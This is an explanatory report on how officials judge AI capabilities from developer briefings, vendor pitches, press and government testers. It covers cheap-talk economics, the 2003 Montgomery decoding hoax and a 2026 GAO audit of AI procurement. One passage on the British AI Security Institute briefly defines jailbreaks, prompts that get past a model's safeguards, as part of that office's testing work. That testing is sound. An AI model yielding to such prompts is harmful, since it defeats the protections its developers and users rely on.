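# How officials learn what AI can do from company briefings, sales pitches and press coverage

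## Where officials get their picture of AI

Governments now make many decisions that depend on what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, such as whether to restrict a model's export, buy it for a ministry, or warn hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack. Ministers make the largest of these decisions, and legislators and their staff write the laws. Desk officers, who follow one country or subject for a defence, intelligence or foreign-policy agency, draft the threat assessments that ministers read. These are judgements of what could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how soon it could happen.

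Hardly any officials can find out for themselves what an advanced model can do. They can learn something by using a chatbot, but the questions that matter for policy mostly concern frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and often a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. Testing whether such a model could break into a well-defended network requires access to it, specialist skill and a good deal of elicitation, the testers' word for using prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts to get a model's best performance. A casual try usually finds less than the model can do. Officials therefore depend on what others tell them, and most of these sources have a stake in the answer.

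### Six sources and who controls them

| Source | Who chooses what the official sees | What the official can check |
|---|---|---|
| Company briefing: a private or classified meeting in which a developer tells officials what its models can do and what risks they carry | The developer | Very little in the room; afterwards, whatever data or access the developer agrees to hand over |
| Demonstration: a live or recorded showing of a model doing a task | The presenter, who picked the task and knows how the rehearsals went | That the model did this task once, though not how often it fails |
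| Sales pitch from a vendor, a company that sells or hopes to sell a product to the government | The vendor | Other customers' experience, and a trial if the buyer insists on one |
| System card: the document in which a developer reports its own tests of a model at release | The developer, which designs most of the tests and writes them up | Outsiders can repeat some tests once the model is public, but not those on unreleased versions |
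| Press coverage | Reporters and editors, who often start from an announcement or a leak | Whether the story rests on anyone besides the company |
| Government testers | The testers, within the access that the developer grants | Methods and results, if the testers share them |

These sources repeat one another. For example, a developer announces a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models), a newspaper prints it, and a vendor puts the article in a slide. A desk officer who sees the number three times may feel that three people have confirmed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they pick. This slightly overstates the case, since the British and American governments both run testing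 offices, though these also test with the developers' consent.

### Why companies know more than governments

The imbalance arose because the US government funded and helped develop earlier strategic technologies, which gave it inside knowledge of them, but had no such role in frontier AI. The critical information stays inside private companies, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out. A developer's staff know how a model behaves before anyone adds safeguards, which tests it failed, and what went wrong when people used it. CSET expects companies to resist disclosing advanced capabilities because competitors would learn of them, and to hesitate to report incidents because doing so could harm their reputations. Companies can still advertise the same capabilities to win customers, so the information that reaches officials is one-sided as well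 as limited.

Hiring specialists would close part of the gap, but governments find it hard. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), LawAI, a legal research institute, found that the vast majority of American specialists in AI security work outside government. The existing federal teams are typically small and overstretched. Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and the highest security clearances can take more than a year. One of the more promising schemes for borrowing outside experts excludes for-profit companies, which employ many of the people an agency would want. Many specialists also hold stock options in an AI developer, which makes them harder to recruit under conflict-of-interest rules.

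Government agencies have information that companies lack, including intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse models and classified data about weapons. A developer can establish that its model answers questions about nuclear physics well, but judging whether the answers would help somebody build a bomb falls to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which evaluates the models of one leading developer, Anthropic, for nuclear and radiological risks. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies, and technology firms and policy groups worried that the government was not being open with them about how it assessed models.

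### Technical advice in the US Congress

Long before AI, American legislators noticed that they depended on experts with a stake in the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees too often took advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. A legislator could make the same complaint about AI developers at a hearing in 2026.

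In 1972, Congress created its own agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), overseen by six senators and six representatives drawn equally from the two parties. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies, which set out the likely effects of a technology without recommending a specific policy. Its critics called it slow, costly and sometimes biased, and argued that other bodies could do the same work. In 1995, during a wider drive to shrink the government, Congress stopped OTA's funding, which had reached $21.3 million a year. Congress never repealed the OTA statute, which forbids the agency to operate laboratories or test facilities, so a revived OTA would have to rely on other organizations' tests for evidence about frontier models.

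The nearest replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) gives STAA's staff as 49 in 2019 and a projected 175 in 2025. OTA was legally capped at 143 employees in its last decade, though it also used many contractors. STAA published 32 technology assessments between 2019 and early 2025, including two on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. GAO also offers members of Congress quick consultations, some within 24 hours, which addresses the old complaint that OTA was too slow.

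STAA has less standing than OTA had. No law establishes the team, and it covers wind energy, critical minerals and regenerative medicine as well as AI. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, has drafted a bill to change this. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make STAA permanent within GAO, authorise it for an initial ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for members of Congress to introduce the bill. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute called STAA "better than nothing" but not a full substitute for OTA. Germany never closed its equivalent office, and had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

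Congressional staff work to short deadlines. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that aides come to him saying, "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI." His organisation trains such aides, and one of the programmes it co-sponsors includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Even training that could make aides less dependent on companies therefore relies partly on those companies. Transformer argues that company-funded briefings fill the gap where technical knowledge is missing.

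Lobbying figures give a rough idea of the scale. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by the campaign group Issue One, put the 2025 federal lobbying of eight large technology firms at $71 million. Meta spent $26.29 million of that, Google's parent company Alphabet $16.62 million, the chip designer Nvidia $4.95 million and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, $2.99 million. These sums cover all the firms' lobbying, including on children's safety and TikTok's ownership. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counted only AI-related work and found that lobbyists in Washington took in almost $130 million for it that year.

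*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on AI issues at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Corporations or their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings. Tanglis and O'Grady work for Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter regulation, but their data come from public filings. AI may be a minor item for many of these lobbyists, and the filings record the topic and the money but not what anyone told an official.

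The newest developers are catching up fast in lobbying. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

### The government testers

Britain and the United States each have an office that can test frontier models directly, which the people in the previous paragraphs cannot do. Such testing counts as independent evaluation when someone other than the developer designs and runs the tests, with direct access to the model.

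The British office is the AI Security Institute (AISI). It has no regulatory powers, but it is allowed to pay above the usual civil service limits and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so its findings can reach the prime minister quickly. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities and for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Developers' system cards list weaknesses that AISI found.

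The American office started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models under voluntary agreements with their makers. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the office has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Meta spent more than $25 million on lobbying in 2025.

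In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of NIST would fill in. Between the two departures, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

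Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, in a letter released at the end of June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

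In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would transfer to the White House. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former government officials who said the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Both are predictions, but the second is plausible because nobody is required to act on the centre's advice, so it gains some influence from being near the president.

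The halt in publication matters more to most officials than the organisation chart. CAISI still runs tests, but a senator or state regulator who could once read its reports now learns a result only if someone in the administration passes it on. This makes the government's own test results resemble one more private briefing. Some work involving the centre is still published. In late October, Scale AI published a benchmark of chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISI, meant to help agencies judge models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale is also an interested party, with 44 lobbyists on AI issues in 2025 by Tanglis and O'Grady's count.

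### The case for briefings

People who defend company briefings point out that developers know their models first. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, its maker can tell the agencies that protect power grids and banks before anyone else has the model, so those agencies can start on repairs. Even a flawless independent report would come too late for that if it arrived half a year later.

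Developers also see attacks on their systems that no agency sees. CSET describes two-way sharing of this intelligence between companies and agencies as well-established best practice, and gives the example of Microsoft and OpenAI jointly monitoring attackers. Although CSET favours disclosure in general, even of fairly sensitive information, it sees a possible security reason for keeping some of these exchanges private, since a government may want to keep others uncertain about a capability while it works out a response.

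Reputation also gives developers a reason not to exaggerate, since a developer that deals with the same agencies year after year loses a lot if they catch it. Some companies have even asked for more scrutiny. In 2026, OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which a company would be unlikely to do if it relied on nobody checking its claims.

The objection to company briefings is that they inevitably carry messages that suit the company. Defenders can fully accept this and still want the briefings, because a company can be right about something it has a stake in. They and the critics still disagree about how much officials can learn from a company that gains by being believed.

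### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

Economists have worked on that question since the early 1980s. They call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), showed that such talk can still give the listener some information. In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener has to choose an action and wants it to match the number, while the speaker wants it to be somewhat higher.

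Precise statements are then useless, since the speaker would inflate them and the listener knows it. Rough categories such as "low" and "high" can still be informative, because a speaker with a low number may prefer to say "low" honestly if saying "high" would lead the listener to go further than even the speaker wants. The further apart the two parties' interests are, the fewer categories the speaker can credibly use. If the speaker wants an action that is higher than the listener would choose by a quarter of the whole range or more, no message carries any information.

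With verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), was among those who showed that this can lead sellers to reveal even middling results. Suppose a product scores 1, 2 or 3 on some test, each equally likely, and the seller can show the result or hide it. If every seller hid it, buyers would assume the average, 2, so a seller with a 3 does better by showing it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a 1 or a 2 and assume 1.5, so a seller with a 2 also shows the result. After that, buyers assume that any seller who stays silent has a 1.

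The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has a result, the seller losing nothing by revealing it, and both agreeing on which results are good. These conditions hold only weakly for frontier AI. Officials often don't know which tests a developer ran, and disclosing results can help the developer's competitors. A dangerous ability is bad news for a regulator but may be excellent news for an investor or a defence customer, so officials cannot be sure whether to adjust a company's claims up or down. Demonstrations are partial evidence, because the official sees the model do the task but the presenter chose which task to show.

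### A worked example

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous ability, and the company that made the model then says it does. How much should the official change that estimate?

How much an official should believe a company's claim that its model has an ability depends on how likely the company is to make the claim when it is true and when it is false. If 20 of 100 similar models have the ability, the official's new probability that this model has it is the number of those 20 for which the company would make the claim, divided by the number of all 100 for which it would. More generally, if p is the starting probability, t the chance of hearing the claim when it is true and f the chance of hearing it when it is false, the new probability is p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

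| What the official believes about the source | True claims, from 20 models | False claims, from 80 models | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker would say so 95% of the time if true, 5% if false | 19 | 4 | 19 of 23, or 83% |
| The maker would say so 95% of the time if true, 60% if false | 19 | 48 | 19 of 67, or 28% |
| The maker would say so 95% of the time either way | 19 | 76 | 19 of 95, or 20% |
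| An independent test, right 90% of the time, finds the ability | 18 | 8 | 18 of 26, or 69% |

The officials in the first three rows hear the same sentence from the same company, and all do the arithmetic correctly. If the model lacks the ability, the official who is 83% sure it has it has fallen for hype, and if the model does have it, the official who is only 20% sure has dismissed a sound warning. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about how the company behaves when it has nothing to report, and officials seldom have a good enough record of that behavior to settle the question.

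The company in the second row speaks up so readily that the official would learn more from its silence than from its speaking up. Had it kept quiet, the probability would have fallen from 20% to 3%.

News coverage makes it easy to count the same claim twice. Suppose the second official, now at 28%, reads an article that repeats the company's statement and treats it as a second, equally reliable source. Repeating the calculation raises the official's estimate to 39%, even though the article adds no new evidence. An independent test does add evidence, provided its errors are unrelated to the company's motives. If the test finds the ability, the trusting official's estimate rises from 83% to 98% and the dismissive official's from 20% to 69%, so both now think the system probably has the ability.

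A test can also provide evidence that a model lacks an ability, which a maker's claim can't do if the maker would say the same thing either way. If an official starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and the 90% test finds nothing, that estimate should drop to 3%. This figure depends on good elicitation, meaning that testers get models to show the abilities they have. Suppose 20 of 100 models have the ability, but testers can elicit it in only half of those. They would miss 10 models and correctly pass 72 of the other 80. A clean result should then leave the official at 12%, since 10 of the 82 models that passed have the ability.

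## A contractor's false decoding software and the terror alert of December 2003

At the end of 2003 the US government raised its national terror alert and grounded about 30 passenger flights, in large part because of a claim by a software contractor in Reno, Nevada. Dennis Montgomery, the chief technology officer and part owner of a small firm, eTreppid Technologies, said his software could decode messages for terrorists that were hidden in television broadcasts. The officials who acted on his claim did not know how the software worked.

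Most of the public evidence comes from lawsuits and two reporters. For *Pentagon Conman*, Roston (2010) interviewed former eTreppid employees and intelligence officers. James Risen retold the story in his book *Pay Any Price* (2014), and Montgomery sued him for defamation. The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Montgomery v. Risen* (2016), sets out the book's account and the FBI reports and official statements Risen relied on. Many of the intelligence officers are anonymous, and some of the named witnesses were in litigation with Montgomery.

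### From Reno to the White House

Montgomery had a two-year degree in medical technology. Before turning to Washington, he offered his video software to Hollywood for colouring old films and to Las Vegas casinos for spotting cheats, with little success, as Judge Pillard recounted in *Montgomery v. Risen* (2017), the ruling on his appeal. His financial backer was Warren Trepp, a former junk-bond trader. Trepp's political contacts got Montgomery access to the CIA's Directorate of Science and Technology, Roston explained in Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2009). The directorate makes and breaks codes and designs the agency's gadgets.

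In 2003 a CIA team moved into an unused office at eTreppid and fitted it with cipher locks, safes and a heavy-duty shredder. Montgomery told the team that the video feed of Al Jazeera, the Qatari news channel, contained hidden bar codes and that his software turned them into letters and numbers. Some strings began with AF, AA or UA and ended in digits, like the flight numbers of Air France, American Airlines and United. Others looked like latitudes and longitudes, though sometimes he produced only a latitude. By Risen's account, Montgomery left it to the CIA to say what the strings meant, so the most frightening part of the claim, the list of targets, came from the agency's own analysts. Younge's *CIA blunder on al-Jazeera terror messages* lists the White House, Seattle's Space Needle and Tappahannock, a Virginia town of 2,000 people, among those targets.

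Risen writes that the head of the directorate, Donald Kerr, believed the claim and persuaded the CIA's director, George Tenet, who took it straight to President Bush. Jose Rodriguez, a former official of the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, gives John Brennan a larger role. Brennan then ran the office that distributed threat intelligence across the government, and Rodriguez said in an interview quoted in emptywheel's *Why Is Jose Rodriguez Hanging Out John Brennan NOW?* that Brennan was the one bringing the material to the White House. Risen and Rodriguez may both be right if they are describing different meetings. Rodriguez says his own centre was sceptical, so he had a reason to stress who passed the material on.

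On Sunday 21 December, the homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, announced that the terror alert was rising from yellow to orange, the second-highest level, and cited "credible sources". Bush grounded a series of flights from France, Britain and Mexico. A former senior CIA official told Risen that people at a White House meeting in the week after Christmas briefly but seriously discussed shooting down airliners over the Atlantic.

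Accounts differ on how much Montgomery's work contributed to the alert. Senior officials told NBC News in 2005 that the decoding was the key information behind it. Ridge conceded to NBC that there had been no secret messages, but said that the analysis was only one factor and that raising the alert was not a mistake. Roston, by contrast, reports that there were no new informants or intercepts. The flight cancellations are easier to trace to Montgomery, because officials took the flight numbers from his output.

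### Faked demonstrations

Montgomery was also selling software to the armed forces. He said it could pick out weapons and faces in video from Predator drones, and officers came to Reno to see it work. Jim Bauder, who worked on eTreppid's video games, told the FBI and Roston about one of these visits. Montgomery took him into an office, closed the door and the blinds, and told him to listen on an open phone line and press the space bar when he heard a tone. Montgomery went out to the scrubland behind the building and ran about in front of a camera with a plastic toy bazooka. Bauder pressed the key at the tone, and a square appeared around Montgomery on the screen. Bauder concluded that, to the visitors watching another computer, the square looked like the software's work.

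Trepp told the FBI a similar story that he had heard from employees. Another employee, Jesse Anderson, told Air Force investigators that he had to press a key whenever a bazooka appeared on the video. The accounts differ in small details, and Trepp was fighting Montgomery in court, but in all of them a person presses the key. Montgomery says that the employees lied and that an Air Force report verified his tests.

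Even a carefully chosen demonstration normally shows the product doing the task, but if Bauder and Anderson are right, the officers at eTreppid saw a person do it. Roston reports that one former employee admitted to helping with as many as 40 fake demonstrations. An officer who saw all 40 would have learned no more about the software than one who saw a single demonstration, since the square would have appeared whether or not the software existed. Choosing the object and the moment would have helped little, because an employee watching the camera's picture could still have pressed the key. To catch the trick, the officers needed to run the software on their own computer and their own recordings, with nobody from eTreppid at a keyboard.

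### Secrecy and the French test

Only a handful of people at the CIA knew that the decoded messages came from Montgomery. A slightly larger group, including people at the White House and the Department of Homeland Security, knew that they supposedly came from Al Jazeera. Eventually the CIA's leaders ordered the science directorate to reveal its source to small groups from other branches, and some experienced counterterrorism officers were furious. One asked for the algorithms but did not get them, and he told Roston that he was ordered to shut up.

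Officials didn't need to understand software to doubt the bar codes. Montgomery never explained how he found them, and nobody else could find them. Someone at Al Jazeera would have had to insert them into the broadcasts, and every terrorist would have needed a device to decode them, with no obvious advantage over simpler ways of sending a message. The lack of an attack did little to expose the error, because anyone who believed in the codes could conclude that cancelling flights had prevented one.

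On 4 January 2004 a senior CIA official flew to Reno and promised in writing, on eTreppid's letterhead, that the government would not reveal the firm's name or "unilaterally use or otherwise take" the Al Jazeera technology. Such a promise protects an inventor from theft, but it also left Montgomery in a strong position to refuse an inspection.

After repeated cancellations of Air France flights, the CIA had to tell French intelligence where the warnings came from. This led to a check by a technology company, which tried to find or re-create the codes in Al Jazeera's transmissions and settled the matter by establishing that what Montgomery described was not there. Roston says the CIA and the French commissioned the company together, while Risen says French officials arranged it.

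Risen, whose sources included William Murray, the CIA's station chief in Paris, adds that the picture had too few pixels to hold hidden bar codes or numbers. But a small part of an image can hide something as short as a flight number, so the finding presumably concerned only bar codes of the kind Montgomery described.

According to *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA* (Daub, 2014), the French engineers obtained and analysed Montgomery's software. Montgomery said they never had it, and offered this as a reason to doubt their result. The District Court was not persuaded. His decoding claim was about the broadcasts, which anyone with a recording could examine.

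The CIA dropped the decoding in 2004. According to Roston, the agency asked its counterintelligence staff to find out where it had gone wrong, but Risen writes that the CIA never investigated. In written answers to the Senate before he became CIA director in 2013, Brennan confirmed that the technology had not provided accurate information.

### The contracts that followed

Other agencies kept buying from eTreppid. In 2004 the US Special Operations Command gave the company a $30 million contract, without competing bids, for video compression and automatic target recognition. Montgomery received a top-secret clearance that February, two months after the alert. A clearance is a judgement that a person can keep secrets, not evidence that their product works. eTreppid also kept trying to sell the decoding, and Trepp later told a judge that he had asked the government for $100 million.

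In January 2009, five years after the false alarm, the Air Force signed a $3 million research contract with Montgomery's next company, Blxware, and apparently paid $2.5 million of it. Roston obtained a heavily redacted copy of the contract and concluded from it that the Al Jazeera technology was part of the deal. Talking Points Memo's *Bush Admin Raised Terror Alert* quotes an official as saying they were just looking at the software to see whether there was anything there. That is a sensible reason for a research contract, but in 2016 the Air Force told Risen's lawyers that it had tried to validate the software and could not, because Blxware never provided a copy. Federal rules on testing AI before purchase came many years after the contract.

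Nobody has published a full account of the money Montgomery's companies received from the government. Roston estimated $30 million to $40 million, while The Daily Beast's *Computer Nerd Conned U.S. Military* gives more than $20 million over eight years. The figures may differ partly because a contract's stated value can differ from what the government eventually pays.

According to Risen, Montgomery won the later contracts because the CIA was reluctant to tell the Pentagon much about its experience with him, and defence officials apparently did not realise what the agency thought of him. *Code Orange* (Harper's, 2009) argues that the secret classifications officials gave his work helped him win more of it. Montgomery seems to have understood their value. Former employees told Roston that he kept rolls of "classified" stickers and put them on random garbage.

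### State secrets and the missing software

A dispute over money exposed the faked demonstrations. Montgomery left eTreppid in January 2006, and the firm said afterwards that someone had deleted its software and source code. The FBI investigated, and employees told agents about the bazooka.

Trepp and Montgomery also fought each other in a Nevada court, where the Justice Department stepped in and invoked the state secrets privilege. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Garvey and Liu, 2011) describes this as a rule, created by judges, that lets the federal government resist a court's order to disclose information if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The privilege covered certain documents in the Nevada case, but the court's order expressly left the two sides free to demand the software, its source code and its technical specifications. The government would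 presumably have protected the code first if it had believed that the software could read al-Qaeda's messages.

The Nevada court ordered Montgomery to produce the software and, when he refused, imposed a penalty of $2,500 a day. He settled the case without producing it. In his suit against Risen he again refused at first, then said he had given his only copy to the FBI, on drives that by his count held 51.6 million files. He had handed the drives over two days before a hearing on the question. Two months later he swore he did not believe he had ever had access to the software or given it to the FBI.

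Montgomery lost the case in July 2016 and the appeal in November 2017. He had to show that Risen's statements were false, but he produced neither the software nor any detailed evidence of how it worked. Both courts doubted his claim that the software was classified, but neither ruled that it was a fake.

Montgomery denies that he deceived anyone. He says that the CIA proposed the analysis of Al Jazeera to him in late 2003, that he followed direct orders from the CIA and the National Security Agency, and that CIA staff were still visiting his offices in late 2004. He also says that the military used his technology to help target drone strikes, and he swore in the defamation case that the government was still using it successfully. He accuses officials of blaming him for their own bad decisions, and he has a point, since the CIA interpreted the strings and the president grounded the planes.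 Montgomery takes the secrecy and the repeated contracts as proof that officials thought his work important. They may well have thought so, but that doesn't show the technology worked, because they also thought so in December 2003, when they acted on its false results.

### Expertise or permission to test

The people who vouched for Montgomery worked in the CIA's own science and technology branch, so it isn't clear that better experts would have helped the officials. Frances Townsend, the White House adviser who chaired daily meetings about the threat, told Roston that the bar codes had sounded far-fetched to her but that she and her colleagues were "relying on technical people" to say whether they were feasible.

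Risen blames ignorance of both technology and al-Qaeda. The charge of technical ignorance has some force, because professional codebreakers should have wondered why only one man could find these codes. Ignorance of al-Qaeda is harder to accept as an explanation for the CIA as a whole, since its counterterrorism officers rejected the story as soon as they heard it. The agency had people who understood codes and people who understood al-Qaeda, but secrecy kept most of them from consulting each other. The directorate in charge was also protecting a source it had brought in, and it stood to lose if the source proved worthless.

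Sceptics inside the CIA mainly lacked permission from their own superiors to test Montgomery's claim. They needed those superiors to tell them what the claim was, let them examine it and listen to the result. They did not need Montgomery's permission or his software, because the agency could record Al Jazeera and look for bar codes itself, much as the company working with the French later did. The CIA promised to leave his technology alone only two weeks after the alert, so that promise cannot explain why nobody tested the claim beforehand.

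Townsend does not regret acting on the warning, and her defence is good for the first days. Testing takes time, and an official who sees even a one in a hundred chance of an attack on a particular flight can reasonably ground it. But officials could have tested the claim while the planes were grounded. Her defence also does not excuse the Air Force for paying, in January 2009, to look into a technology that the CIA had known for years to be worthless.

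## Buying AI from vendors: the 2026 audit of US agencies

Montgomery was an extreme case. Most federal AI purchases are of ordinary products, such as office chatbots or software that reads benefit claims, and officials usually first hear what these can do from the company selling them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit that Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis requested, describes how well agencies cope with this reliance on vendors. The issue matters more as agencies use more AI, and their use reportedly more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

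### How GAO gathered its evidence

The auditors looked at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. At Commerce they mainly studied government-wide work on standards and testing. At the other four they picked 13 purchases to study closely, including face matching at airports, software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking, and Maven, which picks out possible military targets in imagery for people to assess. Between October 2024 and April 2026 they read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible.

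GAO sorted the officials' difficulties into six areas: finding experts, protecting the government's data and intellectual property, slow purchasing procedures, defining requirements and contract terms, testing, and price. It started with the problems that most of the five agencies had raised, then checked that all five had them. The unanimity is therefore slightly less striking, because some officials confirmed problems when asked rather than raising them themselves. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they cannot show how common any problem is across the government. It relied on documents and interviews and did not test the products.

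The audit covers only purchasing, so it has no evidence on how a desk officer judges what a foreign model can do or how soon a new ability might become dangerous. Buyers have some advantages over desk officers, such as being able to demand a trial or refuse to pay. If buyers struggle to check what companies tell them, people who write threat assessments probably find it harder.

### When the vendor makes the first move

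In agency-directed buying, officials start with a need and look for something that meets it. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, wanted help with local communities' plans to limit damage from disasters, and ordered a generative AI tool through GSA's catalogue of approved suppliers.

In vendor-driven buying, a company brings AI to an agency that has not specified a need for it. For example, GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor included a customer support chatbot. GSA officials told the auditors that the chatbot was an extra and that they had not defined a requirement for one. GAO's other example is medical software with AI functions, which the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ordered through a GSA catalogue.

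An agency that buys this way gets new features quickly, without months of planning. But its contract may contain no terms about AI, which raises the risk of unexpected costs and of model drift, a gradual loss of reliability. Officials also have a harder time judging a sales pitch. If an agency has written down that a maintenance chatbot must answer nine out of ten queries correctly, an official can reject one that does worse. Without a written requirement, the official relies on the same salesperson to explain why the agency needs a chatbot and to say that this one is good enough.

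Even an agency that knows it wants AI can neglect to define what vendors must deliver. The Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as fast as possible. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the programme depended on. They are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts.

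### Experts and prices

Officials at all five agencies had trouble getting data scientists, software engineers and other specialists. At VA, the team behind a system for assessing veterans' benefit claims told GAO that they lacked the expertise to set good criteria for choosing between proposals. They were unsure what to ask vendors, which is a more basic problem than being unable to check the answers. Buyers in that position may take their criteria from the proposals, which favours whatever the vendors do well.

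Prices are easier to judge than performance, at least when they appear in the proposal. The Army wants AI to improve targeting on the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, and received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Officials calculated that the fees would total more than $500 million a year (implying a fleet of roughly 1,700 vehicles), on top of the cost of the vehicles themselves. They rejected this and are looking for a cheaper kind of licence. They could calculate the total from the quoted fee and the fleet size, but they would have needed a trial to find out whether the software improved targeting.

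Army officials working on AI infrastructure said buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the cost of the computing needed to keep it running. Value for money also depends on performance, so a buyer who can't measure performance can't really judge whether a price is worth paying. GSA runs a platform called USAi that gives agencies access to several companies' chat models, and its staff test the models repeatedly, partly to see whether a new version justifies what is often a much higher price. In January 2023, VA dropped its software for detecting suicidal thinking before it entered production, because officials decided it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

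### Test data that the vendor cannot see

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued rules on buying AI in April 2025. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by OMB director Vought (2025), tells agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use. Agencies must also test products "to the greatest extent practicable" when they compare proposals. GAO's summary lists this testing as something OMB only encourages, and an official in a hurry could easily read the requirement that way.

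The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the system after the award. For any independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should have no access to these data, which should match as closely as possible what the system will process in use. Vought included this requirement in the contract terms for continuing tests, but the reasons for it apply equally before an award.

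Suppose an agency wants software that spots damaged houses in aerial photographs. It has photographs from one hurricane, half of which show damaged houses, and inspectors have recorded whether each one shows damage. The agency sends some of these photographs, with the inspectors' answers, to three vendors as samples and keeps the rest. It also has photographs from a tornado, which no vendor has seen.

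| Product | Correct on the sample photographs | Correct on hidden photographs of the same hurricane | Correct on hidden photographs of the tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which has learned what damage looks like | 88% | 87% | 84% |
| B, which has memorised the samples | 99% | 60% | 55% |
| C, which calls any house near standing water damaged | 93% | 92% | 50% |

An agency that tests on the samples will buy B, which does little better than a coin toss on anything new. If it tests on hidden photographs of the same hurricane, it will reject B but buy C, which does well because floodwater happened to surround most of the damaged houses. The agency can see that C has learned nothing about damage only by testing it on the tornado photographs, so the test data have to be both hidden and typical of the disasters the agency will face. The vendors of B and C need not have cheated, since engineers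 who receive sample photographs will train on them and may sincerely believe the resulting score. A footnote in a federal AI memo, which the ACLU (2025) published after a freedom-of-information request, also warns that a model trained on the data meant for checking it can look accurate in tests and do worse in the real world.

Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that a model for assessing disaster damage struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those it was trained on.

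OMB's rules have wide exceptions. They do not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems, so they would not have made the CIA test Montgomery's decoding. They also exempt common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, through which a vendor can easily supply AI that the agency did not request. An agency may let the vendor do the testing if it oversees the work closely and, where practicable, gets enough detail for someone else to verify the results. The rules apply to contracts advertised from the end of September 2025. Every contract that GAO read was signed before then, so the audit cannot show whether the rules work.

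### Lessons that nobody wrote down

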